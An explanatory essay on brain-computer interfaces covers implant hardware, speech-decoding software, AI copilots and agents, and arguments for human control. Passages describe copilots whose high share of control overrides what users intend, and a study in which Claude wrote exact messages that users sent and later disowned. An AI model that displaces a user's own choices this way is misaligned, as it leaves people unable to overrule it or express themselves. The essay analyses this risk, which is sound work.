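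Synchron's Stentrode is a mesh tube with 16 electrodes that doctors push through the blood vessels into a large vein beside the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull. A wire runs back through the neck to a unit below the collarbone, according to *Brain-computer interface* (2026), a review for clinicians. Placing the device took a median of 20 minutes in a six-person American trial (MedTech Dive). Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that nobody in the trial had a serious device-related problem in the brain or blood vessels within a year.

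An earlier study of four people also found no blocked veins at 12 months, but the participants took two anti-clotting drugs for three months and aspirin for the rest of the year. That is a nuisance for patients and a more serious drawback for healthy people. In sheep, tissue grew over the device and the vein wall changed shape, while the electrical readings stayed stable. Xing and colleagues conclude that the human data can't show whether doctors could safely remove a Stentrode years later.

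Scalp electrodes (EEG) need no surgery, and their side effects are mostly headaches and tiredness that pass after a short rest. But the brain's electric fields spread out as they pass through the head, which blurs the signal. Aleph argues that even millions of sensors wouldn't fix this, because the blurring happens before the signal reaches them.

| Device | What it picks up | Delay of the signal | Longest reported use in people | Getting it in | Getting it out |
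|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah array | Single neurons in a few millimetres of cortex | Milliseconds | 10 years for stimulation; over 5 in BrainGate | Opening the skull and piercing the cortex | Surgery |
| Neuralink's threads | Single neurons and small groups | Milliseconds | Under 3 years | Opening the skull; a robot inserts the threads | Surgery |
| Surface film | Larger groups over a wider area | Milliseconds | 7.5 years | Opening the skull | Surgery |
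| Stentrode | Large groups near one vein | Milliseconds | 1 year in the trials above | Through a vein | Unknown after long use |
| Scalp electrodes | Very large groups, mostly near the surface | Milliseconds | No fixed limit | No surgery | Take off the cap |
| Ultrasound | Blood flow across much of the brain | Seconds | Early studies only | No surgery | Take off the device |

Xing and colleagues say the evidence doesn't support ranking the implants by safety. The groups are tiny, and one programme counts participant-days while another counts patients or electrical pulses.

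### Why ultrasound is slow

Ultrasound tracks neural activity through changes in blood flow, not through the electrical signals of neurons. When neurons in one spot become active, nearby vessels widen and deliver more blood. A probe sends sound waves into the head, and red blood cells scatter some of the sound back. The echoes from moving blood change from one sound pulse to the next, while those from still tissue stay much the same, so a computer can separate them and map the blood. A decoder then has to infer the neural activity from that map.

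Measuring brain activity through blood flow is slow because the flow starts to rise within a second or so of the activity and takes several seconds to peak. A fast typist presses about 40 keys in four seconds, and the responses to all 40 would merge into a single rise in blood flow. A better probe would give a sharper picture of that rise but wouldn't make it happen sooner.

Ultrasound therefore looks unsuitable for typing or steering a cursor, but it might well work for detecting states that last for seconds, such as what someone is looking at or how they feel about it. Buterin wants an interface that senses his reaction while an AI generates something, and that would be a fairly natural use of ultrasound.

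The skull is the other obstacle, since it absorbs and distorts sound. In June 2026, Aleph published what it believes is the most detailed image of the blood vessels in a living human brain made with ultrasound through the skull. Staff infused tiny gas bubbles into the person's blood for four minutes. Bubbles reflect sound much more strongly than red cells, and if they are sparse enough, software can locate the centre of each one more precisely than the wavelength of the sound would normally allow. Millions of these positions together form a map of the vessels.

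The image shows blood vessels, not thoughts. It also depends on an infusion of bubbles, which people wouldn't want every time they used a computer. Without bubbles, the signal is weaker and the technique for extra detail doesn't work. Aleph still calls bubble-free imaging its "real destination", and hopes that machine learning can recover the signal from raw data, of which standard processing keeps only 0.1 per cent.

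Bridge Neurotech also wants to build a wearable device and is enrolling volunteers for its first human study, according to Constantin (2026), in *Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M to read brains with ultrasound, no implant*. Its founder, Will Biederman, designed the chip in Neuralink's first implants. Merge Labs, backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, is also developing an ultrasound interface. In China, Gestala is starting with chronic pain and hopes to register its device in the first half of 2028, according to Qian (2026), in *成立半年融资近6亿元*.

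Bridge's study is open to healthy adults and to people with a synthetic plate replacing part of the skull. Researchers can therefore find out fairly soon what ultrasound does for someone who isn't ill, which is much harder with implants.

### Neuralink's first recipient

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first Neuralink implant on 28 January 2024. A surgeon removed a disc of skull, and a robot sewed 64 threads into his motor cortex. The threads are thinner than a hair and carry 16 electrodes each, 1,024 in all.

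Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reports the loss of about 85 per cent of the threads and 870 electrodes in the following weeks, as threads pulled out of the brain. The patient's brain had shifted inside the skull up to three times as far as the company expected. Flexible threads should strain the tissue less than stiff needles, but they hang from a device that sits in the skull. Presumably they slid out when the brain moved further than their slack allowed.

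Arbaugh's control of the cursor got worse. He asked whether Neuralink could remove, fix or replace the implant, and its medical team said they would rather avoid another brain operation. Engineers instead changed the software to respond better to groups of neurons and translate their signals into movement more accurately, and they improved the on-screen interface. His scores soon passed their original level, with only about 150 electrodes still working. By July 2024, he was using the implant for up to 70 hours in some weeks, according to NBC New York.

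He might have done better still with the new software and all 1,024 electrodes, so the lost ones weren't necessarily useless. But his case shows that a buyer can't judge an implant by the number of electrodes the company advertises. And someone who wanted the hardware itself repaired would have had no way to get that done.

When Neuralink operated on its second recipient, known as Alex, it reduced the brain's movement during surgery and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain. It also planned to sculpt the inside of the skull and place some threads deeper in future patients. A month after Alex's operation, the company had seen no threads retract. But Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that, at about the same time, Musk estimated that only about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes were giving signals. Both can be true because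 an electrode can stay in place without an active neuron close by.

Later recipients seem to have done well. Tesla North describes a medical student who uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, and a man who beat 10 bits per second on the cursor test within his first week. In January 2026, the company was planning to insert threads straight through the dura, and Musk promised a model with three times the capability later that year. But hours of use and cursor scores don't show how many threads stay in place, since Arbaugh's scores rose after he had lost most of his threads.

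### Who has an implant now

Neuralink had 21 people in its trials in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration has now allowed a pivotal trial, the kind a company uses to support an application to sell its device. The implant remains experimental.

Biederman says that implanted interfaces have reached only about a hundred people worldwide. Xing and colleagues cite a count of 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and adding Neuralink's thirty or so gives roughly the same total. A hundred people are far too few to reveal a complication that affects one user in a thousand.

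China was the first country to approve a brain implant for sale. Its regulator registered Neuracle's NEO on 13 March 2026, and on 13 July a man in Shanghai whose hands had been impaired since a car accident ten years earlier received the first commercial one (Liu, 2026, *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*). NEO's sensors rest on top of the dura, so they never touch the brain (Space Daily, 2026, *China approved the world's first commercial brain implant before Neuralink*). The signals drive an external device that helps the patient move his hand. A second Chinese company, NeuroXess, has a flexible film that goes under the dura, and it entered a fast-track review in July (Qi, 2026, *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*).

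So the first implant to reach the market gives up fine detail to spare brain tissue. That trade makes sense for restoring someone's ability to grasp, but it is probably a step away from what people who want to keep pace with AI hope for.

### Writing into the brain

Stimulation sends signals in rather than reading them out, and its best-developed use is touch. *Brain implant lets a paralyzed man feed himself and pet his dog* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Keith Thomas, who broke his neck in 2020, can feed himself and feel his dog's fur again through implants that bypass the injury.

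Xing and colleagues describe five people who received more than 170 million pulses through Utah arrays in the cortex over periods of 2 to 10 years. On 53 occasions, a sensation continued after the stimulation had stopped. Most of these lingering sensations lasted under ten seconds, the longest lasted nine and a half minutes, and none was painful. The current needed to produce a sensation rose by an average of 3.67 microamps a year, but stimulation still worked in the person followed for ten years.

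These are good results, but the five people received little stimulation: 623 hours over 27 implant-years, or about 23 hours a year each. Someone who kept the device on all day would exceed that yearly amount in less than two days, and nobody knows whether a brain would tolerate all-day stimulation for decades.

Vision implants are less advanced. Electrodes in the visual cortex make people see spots of light, but *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* (2023) notes that one 96-channel array covers only about 3 degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of two fingers at arm's length. Monkeys have had implants with 1,024 channels. In January 2026, Neuralink was still waiting for permission to start human trials of its planned vision implant, Blindsight. Musk expects the implant's first images to look like early Atari graphics.

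A retinal implant called PRIMA, which stimulates surviving cells in the eye rather than the brain, went further and won clearance for sale in Europe in July (Landymore (2026), in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*). In its trial, 38 people received the implant. Three years later, researchers could assess the vision of 18, and 14 of them could read at least 15 more letters on an eye chart. BCI, Decoded (2026), in *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts*, rightly asks what happened to the other 20, but warns against assuming that their devices failed.

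Implants can produce sensations of touch and vision because the brain lays these senses out in maps. Neighbouring points on the hand correspond to neighbouring points in the cortex, and the map is similar from person to person, so a surgeon knows roughly where to put an electrode to produce a feeling in the thumb.

Knowledge has no such map that anyone can read. Suppose a company wanted to load French into someone's brain. To know the word *chien*, a person needs links from its sound and spelling to the movements of her mouth and to what she already knows about dogs. As far as anyone can tell, the brain stores these links as changes in the strength of many connections, spread over several areas and arranged differently in each person. An electrode makes the neurons around its tip fire, but it can't set the strength of a chosen connection. Even the memory implants tested in epilepsy patients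 only helped them store what they were looking at.

For now, a healthy person learns French fastest by reading and hearing it. To load it directly into the brain, scientists would have to find out which connections hold a given piece of knowledge in that particular brain, and which changes would add a new piece without damaging the old ones. They would also need a tool that makes those changes one connection at a time, perhaps millions of times, and a way to check the result in a living person. Researchers can't yet track how connections change in a living brain over days, which also limits progress on brain emulation.

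### A specification for a healthy buyer

The targets below are for someone who can already see, speak and type. Several, particularly the acceptable surgical risk, are judgements, and a buyer who cares less about one can relax it.

| Requirement | What a healthy buyer needs | Best result so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Faster than her own typing or speech | About 5 bits per second of text | Unmet |
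| Signal detail | Single neurons or small groups | Utah arrays and threads record both | Met, in patients |
| Coverage | Enough of the areas she reasons with | Small patches of cortex | Unknown; nobody knows how much is enough |
| Delay | Under 200 milliseconds | 11 milliseconds in sheep | Met by electrodes, unmet by ultrasound |
| Heat | No more than about 1°C of warming | Implants with about 1,000 channels in daily use | Probably met now; unknown for far more channels |
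| Power | A full waking day of use | Up to 17 hours a day | Probably met |
| Wireless link | No plug, and no way in for strangers | Wireless implants in home use | First half met, second half unknown |
| Lifetime | 50 years, or safe replacements | 10 years for touch stimulation in one person; 7.5 years for a surface film | Unmet |
| Surgical risk | Well below 1 per cent over a lifetime, replacements included | Small trials in patients | Unknown for healthy people; unlikely with repeated surgery |
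| Removal | Leaves her no worse off than before | A few removals in patients | Unknown |
| Input | Faster than reading | Touch and spots of light | Unmet |
| Approval | For use by healthy people | NEO, for people with paralysis | Unmet |

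## Software: turning brain signals into the person's own actions

An implant records voltages, and software has to work out from them what the person was trying to do. The signal is rarely clear enough on its own, so the software also guesses from what people usually say or do. These guesses make a device far more useful, but they can also replace what the user meant with something more ordinary. The best-documented case is the speech implant that Casey Harrell uses at home. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes it in enough detail to follow a sentence from his brain to the loudspeaker.

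### From 256 electrodes to a spoken sentence

Harrell was 45 when he joined the BrainGate trial in 2023. His surgeon placed four Utah arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of the motor cortex that controls the muscles of speech. ALS has cut most of the connection between that area and his mouth, but neurons in the area still fire when he tries to speak, and the system decodes these attempts.

The system samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second and, every 20 milliseconds, reduces those samples to two numbers. One is the number of sharp dips in voltage that occur when nearby neurons fire, and the other is the power of the signal in the frequency range where these dips appear. With 256 electrodes, the system produces 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds, or 25,600 a second. The software has to turn these into about one word a second.

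The software starts with sounds. A neural network takes in the 512 numbers and, every 80 milliseconds, gives a probability to each of the 39 sounds of American English, to silence, and to a "blank" that means no new sound has begun. The researchers know which sentence Harrell was attempting in the training data, but not when he began each sound, and the blank lets the network learn the timing.

A simple language model, built from statistics on which words tend to follow which, then turns the sounds into words by searching a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sequences that fit. The words appear on a screen about a fifth of a second behind Harrell. When he finishes a sentence, he selects "Done" or waits six seconds. The software then goes over the whole sentence again, and a larger language model ranks the candidates. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues,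 2026) reports that this model has 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and runs on computers in his home. The final pass usually takes 1.8 seconds, and over 5 seconds for sentences of 20 words or more.

Harrell then checks the result. If the screen shows "Hello how did you?", he can open a correction page by looking at a button and choose from other candidate sentences. If none is right, he selects "did" and gets a list of replacements, including "are". He can also add or delete words, or spell one out on a screen keyboard. Finally, he rates the sentence as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. He can have the sentence read aloud by a synthetic voice trained on recordings from before his illness, or send it to his computer as typed text. A separate decoder moves the computer's cursor when he imagines moving his hand.

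### Retraining while he talks

Signals from the same electrodes change from day to day. An electrode may shift slightly, or a nearby neuron may stop firing, so a decoder that worked on Monday makes more mistakes on Thursday. Older systems made the user stop and repeat practice sentences to correct for this. Harrell's software mostly retrains itself on his ordinary conversation.

It can do this because he rates his sentences. When he marks one as correct, the software can train on the recording of his brain activity paired with the words he meant. After five or six new sentences, it creates an adjustment for that day. It trains on about two-thirds of the new sentences and keeps the rest for testing. It mixes the day's sentences with some from three earlier days, presumably so that the decoder doesn't fit patterns specific to one day. It keeps a new version of the decoder only if that version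 does better on the test sentences. The researchers also occasionally retrain the whole network on everything he has recorded, which takes a day or more on one graphics card.

Harrell and Card report in *Living life through a brain-computer interface* that his morning calibration took about five minutes. The electrodes also helped, because more than 90 per cent of them still picked up regular firing after 19 months, giving the software a fairly good signal to adapt to.

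This method has a weakness, because it depends on Harrell's ratings. If he accepts a sentence that is only close to what he meant, the decoder trains on the error. He told the researchers that he presses the wrong rating less than 1 per cent of the time, but they had no way to check. A fault in the retraining can also go unnoticed for a long time. The supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* lists a "major bug" in the background calibration. The team fixed it on day 412 after surgery, and accuracy rose at once.

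### How well it works at home

Harrell's 56 words a minute is an average over 183,060 sentences, which he produced in more than 3,800 hours of use over nearly two years. He also kept his job. His other options were an expert interpreter, at about 7 words a minute, and a mouse that he steered with his head, at about 6. (Averaged over all 3,800 hours, he produced only 9 words a minute, because he spent most of the time listening, reading or doing something else.)

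In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen while trying to make sounds, the system got more than 99 per cent of words right, at about 31 words a minute. At home he came to prefer mouthing the words silently, which tires him less. In tests of silent speech he averaged 50 words a minute, with 96.5 per cent of words right. So a buyer shouldn't assume he reached 56 words a minute and 99 per cent accuracy at the same time.

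In home use, Harrell rated 92 per cent of sentences at least mostly correct. The system got 53 per cent exactly right, he corrected another 13 per cent himself, and 26 per cent were mostly correct. He calls a sentence mostly correct when at least two-thirds of its words are right, which is a generous standard because a sentence missing the word "not" could meet it with its meaning reversed.

Corrections are slow. Peracha and colleagues found that when he fixed a sentence word by word, the corrections took an average of 46 seconds. These sentences averaged 18 words, which take him about 19 seconds to say at his usual speed, so his rate including corrections is about 17 words a minute. The first version of the software had no correction page, so he had to say the whole sentence again. With the latest version, he fully corrects 59 per cent of the sentences he tries to fix, up from about 40 per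 cent, but he spends longer on each.

The study has obvious limits. It involved one person, whose arrays connect to the computers through metal pedestals in his scalp. Four computers on a cart do the decoding, and he can't take them out of the house. A trained family member or carer spends about 20 minutes a day setting everything up. Harrell also presses most of the buttons with his eyes, and a referee pointed out in the published *Peer Review File* that eye control often fails in late-stage ALS. Harrell would like the system to be portable and wireless, and to turn his brain signals directly into voice without producing text first.

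Neuralink is testing a speech implant without the pedestals. Its VOICE trial started in October 2025 and runs until October 2028, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*. On 28 October 2026, the company announced that one participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in his first week of use. Using a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the implant decoded 5.8 per cent of his words incorrectly (IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026)).

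This is an impressive start. The 2024 report *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* records that 9.8 per cent of the words were wrong when Harrell first tried a vocabulary of that size, on his second day. But Neuralink hasn't said whether its participant was repeating set sentences or talking freely, or whether 75 was his average or his best, so his figure isn't yet comparable with Harrell's. The trial will have only about six participants, and its main purpose is to count medical complications over 12 months, with speech performance as a secondary measure.

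### When the likely word wins

Language models account for much of the accuracy of systems that decode speech from brain signals. The signals for similar sounds are hard to tell apart. A language model can usually identify the intended sound by using statistics on English, but it can also choose the wrong one.

Suppose a man in hospital wants to buy his daughter a present and tries to say "I want a new purse." The decoder is unsure of one sound. The signal favours "purse" over "nurse" by 4 to 1. But after "I want a new", in a conversation about his care, the language model gives "nurse" 20 times the probability of "purse". The software multiplies the two:

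odds of "purse" against "nurse" = 4 × 1/20 = 1/5

It therefore puts the probability of "nurse" at 83 per cent, and the synthetic voice says, in his own accent, that he wants a new nurse. If the signal had favoured "purse" by 100 to 1, the odds would have been 5 to 1 for "purse", and the voice would have said the sentence he intended.

The language model still improves average accuracy. Suppose that the signal alone picks correctly between "nurse" and "purse" 80 per cent of the time, and that people in this situation mean "nurse" 20 times out of 21. Without the language model, the software is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever word they mean. With it, the software always chooses "nurse", because the 20 to 1 odds in favour of "nurse" outweigh the signal's 4 to 1 evidence for "purse". It is then right about 95 per cent of the time overall, but wrong every time someone means "purse".

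This would count as a large improvement on an accuracy test built from ordinary sentences. The errors are hard for a listener to catch, because the language model turns them into passable English. Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" mostly correct, but no listener in the room could have told which part was wrong.

Harrell's comments in the supplement fit this account. He thinks that most of his completely incorrect sentences come from "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word", and that very short sentences are decoded less accurately because the decoder has less context. Since day 361, the system has also fed his recent sentences to the language model, to favour words that suit the topic. This probably improves accuracy until he changes the topic, when it probably reduces it. He can clear this context or switch it off from the menu.

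If a designer gives the language model less weight, the man in hospital will get the word "purse" more often when he means it, but everyone else will get more wrong words in ordinary sentences. No setting is best for both unless the brain signal improves.

### Copilots that finish the movement

Just as the language model helps with speech, an AI copilot helps with movement by inferring what the user is trying to do and carrying out or correcting part of the action. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested two copilots in a 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*.

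The study used scalp electrodes, which pick up a blurred signal, so the user needs a lot of help from the copilot. Four people took part, three without any disability and one paralysed from the waist down. In one task, they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for half a second. With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his rate without it. In the other task, they directed a robotic arm to move four blocks to new places on a table, while the copilot used a camera to find the blocks. The paralysed participant finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't do the task without it.

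These are large gains for a device that needs no surgery, though the 3.9 figure comes from one person. The tasks also suited a copilot. Choosing one of eight targets takes only 3 bits, and everyone involved knew that the user wanted one of the eight. At home, he might want to put the cursor between two of them. A buyer should also ask how a copilot scores when it gets random noise instead of brain signals. If it still hits many of the targets, much of the user's apparent performance comes from the software.

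### What a copilot costs

The simplest way to share control is to blend the two signals:

action = (1 − *a*) × user signal + *a* × AI guess

Here *a* is the AI's share of control, from 0 to 1. At 0 the user has full control, and at 1 her signal has no effect.

Suppose a woman's cursor is midway between two icons, with her email 12 cm to the right and her photographs 12 cm to the left. Her decoded signal is weak and moves the cursor at 2 cm a second towards the icon she wants. She nearly always wants her email, so the copilot guesses email and pushes right at 10 cm a second. When the guess is correct, the cursor approaches her icon at

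2(1 − *a*) + 10*a* = 2 + 8*a* cm per second

When she wants her photographs, the copilot pushes against her, and the speed towards her icon is

2(1 − *a*) − 10*a* = 2 − 12*a* cm per second

| AI's share of control (*a*) | Time to reach her email | Time to reach her photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 0.1 | 4.3 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 0.25 | 3 seconds | Never |
| 0.5 | 2 seconds | Never |
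| 1 | 1.2 seconds | Never |

More help from the copilot always makes the usual action faster and the unusual action slower. Once *a* passes one-sixth, the unusual action becomes impossible, because the cursor moves away from the photographs however hard she tries. In general, she can overrule the copilot only while (1 − *a*) times the strength of her signal exceeds *a* times the strength of the copilot's. People with the weakest signals need the most help, but they lose the ability to overrule the copilot at the lowest values of *a*.

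The usual measure of success, hits per minute, would hide this. Say she tries to reach her email 95 times and her photographs five times, and gives up on an icon after 10 seconds. With no help, she succeeds all 100 times in ten minutes. With *a* at 0.5, she reaches her email all 95 times and spends 50 seconds failing to reach her photographs, for a total of four minutes. Her hit rate rises from 10 a minute to almost 24, even though she can no longer look at her photographs.

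Real copilots can be more flexible. A good one would revise its guess if she kept pushing left, or reduce *a* whenever its guess was doubtful. That would remove the "never" from the table, but she would still have to push against the copilot for a while before it changed course, and only for the things she does rarely. She might reasonably stop trying. Her choices would then look more and more like the copilot's guesses, and if the copilot retrains on what she does, its next guesses will be even harder to overrule.

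Harrell's system contains some small copilots. The software pulls his gaze pointer towards the centre of a button only when he looks near it, so it can't drag the pointer across the screen. While he calibrates the cursor, the software helps him reach the targets, and it withdraws this help as his control improves. He sets the cursor's speed and the click's sensitivity himself.

### Handing over the whole task

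In October 2026, Neuralink demonstrated a much larger transfer of control. 新智元's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) describes a prototype that Neuralink engineers built during a 72-hour visit to the home of Kenneth, a trial participant who has had ALS for seven years. He imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and an AI agent based on Grok, the model from Musk's AI company, takes over his computer and carries out the task. In the demonstration, it opened YouTube. Another of the eight features built during the visit sends his synthetic voice directly into a phone call, and he used it to call his wife for the first time in seven years.

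The article is enthusiastic throughout, but its point about bandwidth is fair. Doing a task with a cursor can take dozens or hundreds of small movements, and the user has to watch all of them. The user can give an agent the same task in one sentence, so each decoded sentence achieves far more with the same electrodes.

In the blend, *a* is 0 while Kenneth states the task and close to 1 afterwards. Whether he remains in control depends on what happens between those two stages and on whether he can interrupt. This hardly matters for opening a video, but in an email to his doctor, the agent would choose the wording, the tone and what to leave out, and he might approve something he would never have written. Buterin's complaint about tools that take one instruction and do the rest still applies when the instruction comes through an implant.

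Decoding errors also matter more when an agent acts on them, because it may carry out the most plausible reading of a garbled request, whereas a human listener can ask what it means. At Neuralink's reported error rate, a ten-word instruction would be decoded without a mistake only 55 per cent of the time (0.942¹⁰) if errors struck words at random. Errors probably cluster in certain sentences, so the actual share is likely to be higher.

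### What to require of the software

Four requirements follow for anyone specifying a system, whether for a patient or for a healthy user.

- Decoding has to stay stable for months with a few minutes of calibration a day. The software should retrain on actions the user has confirmed, keep earlier versions in case an update makes things worse, and show the user a running record of accuracy, so that a fault like the one in Harrell's retraining comes to light sooner. His system meets the first part of this for one person.
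- The user should be able to see when the software is guessing. It could underline a word when the second choice was close, or when the language model overruled the signal. The man in hospital would then have seen "nurse" underlined, with "purse" beside it, before the voice said anything.
- Correcting a sentence should take less time than saying it again. Harrell's corrections take more than twice as long as his sentences, so this remains unmet. With an agent, the check has to come before the action whenever the action is hard to undo, and the user needs a stop command that works without the language model.
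- The user should set the level of help, and zero should be one of the settings. Harrell turns off the rating step three or four times a week, sometimes because he needs to talk fast in an emergency, and he is the right person to make that choice. Sellers should report speed and accuracy at zero help as well as at the recommended setting, with separate figures for requests that the software would not have predicted.

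## The case for keeping augmentation under human control, and the objections

The software requirements above assume that the user should be in charge of her device. This assumption needs a defence, because being in charge takes time and can make results worse. It also covers only part of the problem, since running one device is different from deciding where the whole technology goes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door and people then decide whether to go through it. People therefore act both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it.

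| Who | Control of one device | Control of the technology's direction |
|---|---|---|
| User | Sets the level of help, switches it off | Buys, refuses, votes |
| Maker | Sends updates, sets the price, ends support | Chooses what to develop next |
| State | Approves or bans it, could demand its recordings | Funds research, sets the rules |
| AI | Completes or corrects actions, adjusts stimulation | Designs the next model, advises makers and ministers |

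The arguments from purpose, trust, responsibility and privacy are mostly about the device. The arguments from competition and ownership are mostly about the direction.

### Advice that is always good

Scott Alexander's *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012) tells a very short story about a magic earring that whispers advice. The advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, though not always the best possible, and it aims at the wearer's own happiness. The earring first whispers, "Better for you if you take me off," and never repeats this if the wearer ignores it.

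The earring starts with major decisions and moves on to bedtimes and breakfasts. Eventually it speaks in hisses and clicks that correspond to single muscle movements, and the wearer obeys them by reflex. Most wearers end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. In a book that records the lives of 274 wearers, none regrets following the advice, and all who disobey it regret doing so. But the priests who prepare the bodies for burial notice that the neocortex, the part of the brain used for reasoning and planning, has wasted away.

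The story is useful because it removes the usual complaints about AI advice. The earring makes no mistakes and serves no company, and its wearers are satisfied. What remains is the argument from purpose:

1. Some people want augmentation so that humans go on making the decisions that matter.
2. A wearer who follows the earring in everything no longer makes any decisions.
3. The earring therefore fails these people, however well its wearers live.

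The conclusion follows, but it matters only to people who share the aim in the first premise. Someone who mainly wants a happy life might be content with the earring. The second premise is a matter of degree. A person who takes career advice still decides to take it, while a person who contracts her biceps by 35 per cent on command does not make that decision. Each step in between is small and looks like an improvement to the wearer, so asking wearers whether they regret any particular step would not reveal the problem.

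Taken literally, though, the records imply that everyone who kept the earring on regretted it. They had all disobeyed its first piece of advice, which was to take it off, and nobody ever disobeyed the earring without regret.

### Does the wearer survive?

One of Alexander's readers didn't see why it should matter who was living such a good life. Alexander replied by asking whether the reader would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat the reader's brain, take on the reader's goals, and then live about the same life, only better.

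A 2026 essay, *Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, more or less accepts the worm. It argues that the wearers seem to keep their memories, tastes and affections to the end, and that the earring must be storing these because a wasted neocortex can't. The earring then resembles a mind upload, and the wearer has moved to better hardware. On this reading, the earring's first warning is a form of informed consent, meant for people who would regard the move as death. The writer takes stimulants for ADHD and says they help him do what he already wanted to do. He also points out that people leave the details of their muscle movements to parts of the brain they aren't aware of.

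Commenters objected that the earring's decisions differ from the wearer's own because they are better. If the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the program Stockfish, one wrote, "he will win more games, but he will play less chess". Another reader, commenting on *Sadly, the whispering earring*, added that the earring will imitate the wearer's character only as long as that character makes the wearer happiest. If a different character would make the wearer happier, the earring has a reason to switch to it, and by then the wearer may be unable to notice.

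The commenters seem to have the stronger argument. To predict what will please someone, a system needs a good model of her, but the model needn't be her, any more than an ant lives on inside a scientist who can predict it. Some version of the earring might still preserve the person, but from the outside it would look the same as one that didn't, and by the time anyone worried, the original brain would be gone. A buyer who isn't sure which version she has should want its effects to be reversible.

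Other readers proposed conditions for using the earring. One would wear it for a day or two each week, and take it off for a month whenever it gave advice without a plausible reason. This would keep the wearer's judgement in use and rule out the muscle commands. Another asked whether the wearer learns faster with the earring or without it, since an earring that teaches is a learning aid.

*The Diamond Earrings*, a story on the writer Gwern's website, reverses the problem. The wearer sets his goals when he puts the earring on, and for a year it forces his body to carry them out, even if he screams for rest. The athlete comes back lean and the scholar comes back with a treatise that nobody can refute, and they collapse in tears. They chose their goals but couldn't change their minds afterwards. An AI agent that takes one instruction and can't be interrupted has the same defect, even if it follows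 the instruction exactly.

The discussion thread *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)* quotes Alexander as later saying that the parable was "about the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself". If so, user control would not help, because a person whose own mind always found the best option would have as little left to decide as the earring's wearer. This seems doubtful, because that person would still be working out what to do, while the wearer's brain wastes away from disuse.

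### The price of control, and the freedom to give it up

Human control can reduce performance. *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (Raees, Meijerink and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on how people work with AI, notes that more interaction can expose a system to its users' errors. The forecaster who overruled a better AI lost accuracy this way. This objection is decisive for someone who only wants accurate answers.

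Someone who wants to make her own decisions has a reason to accept worse results, but not every time. She might let the software choose the route to the hospital and keep the choice of treatment for herself. In some cases other people will suffer the worse results. If doctors who overrule an AI miss more tumours than the AI would alone, patients die because doctors have the final say. Defenders of human control should admit this, and they should probably accept automation where people agree on the goal and the AI is demonstrably better at reaching it.

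People may also choose to delegate. Dentosal, who wrote *Sadly, the whispering earring*, uses the AI model Claude as a diary and finally does things they had put off for years. Dentosal calls Claude "a merciful tyrant" but limits its role. It can comment on job offers but not choose between them, and Dentosal thinks it would have been very wrong to have it write the essay. A commenter asks how this differs from the coaches and assistants that rich people already employ. It may not differ much for one user, but a human coach doesn't give similar advice to millions of people at once.

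The best evidence on what people hand over to AI comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Some of the researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Delegation isn't a loss in itself under this definition, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS isn't disempowered. But if a woman who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to write her comment to the planners, and the comment fails to express her view, she is disempowered, even though she could have written a better one.

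Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Some users asked Claude, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, what to write to a romantic partner. Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait, and they appear to have sent the messages as written. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

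Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Approval at the time is therefore a poor sign that delegation serves the user. The share of such conversations in the feedback data also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't say why, and the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next, so they can't estimate how many people regretted handing over a decision. Still, the findings suggest that a free choice to delegate means more when the person knows what she is giving up and can take it back.

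### If the tool is part of the person

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. He always has the notebook with him and trusts it automatically, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind. A brain implant seems to fit this description even better, and if it is part of the user, she has nothing separate from herself to control.

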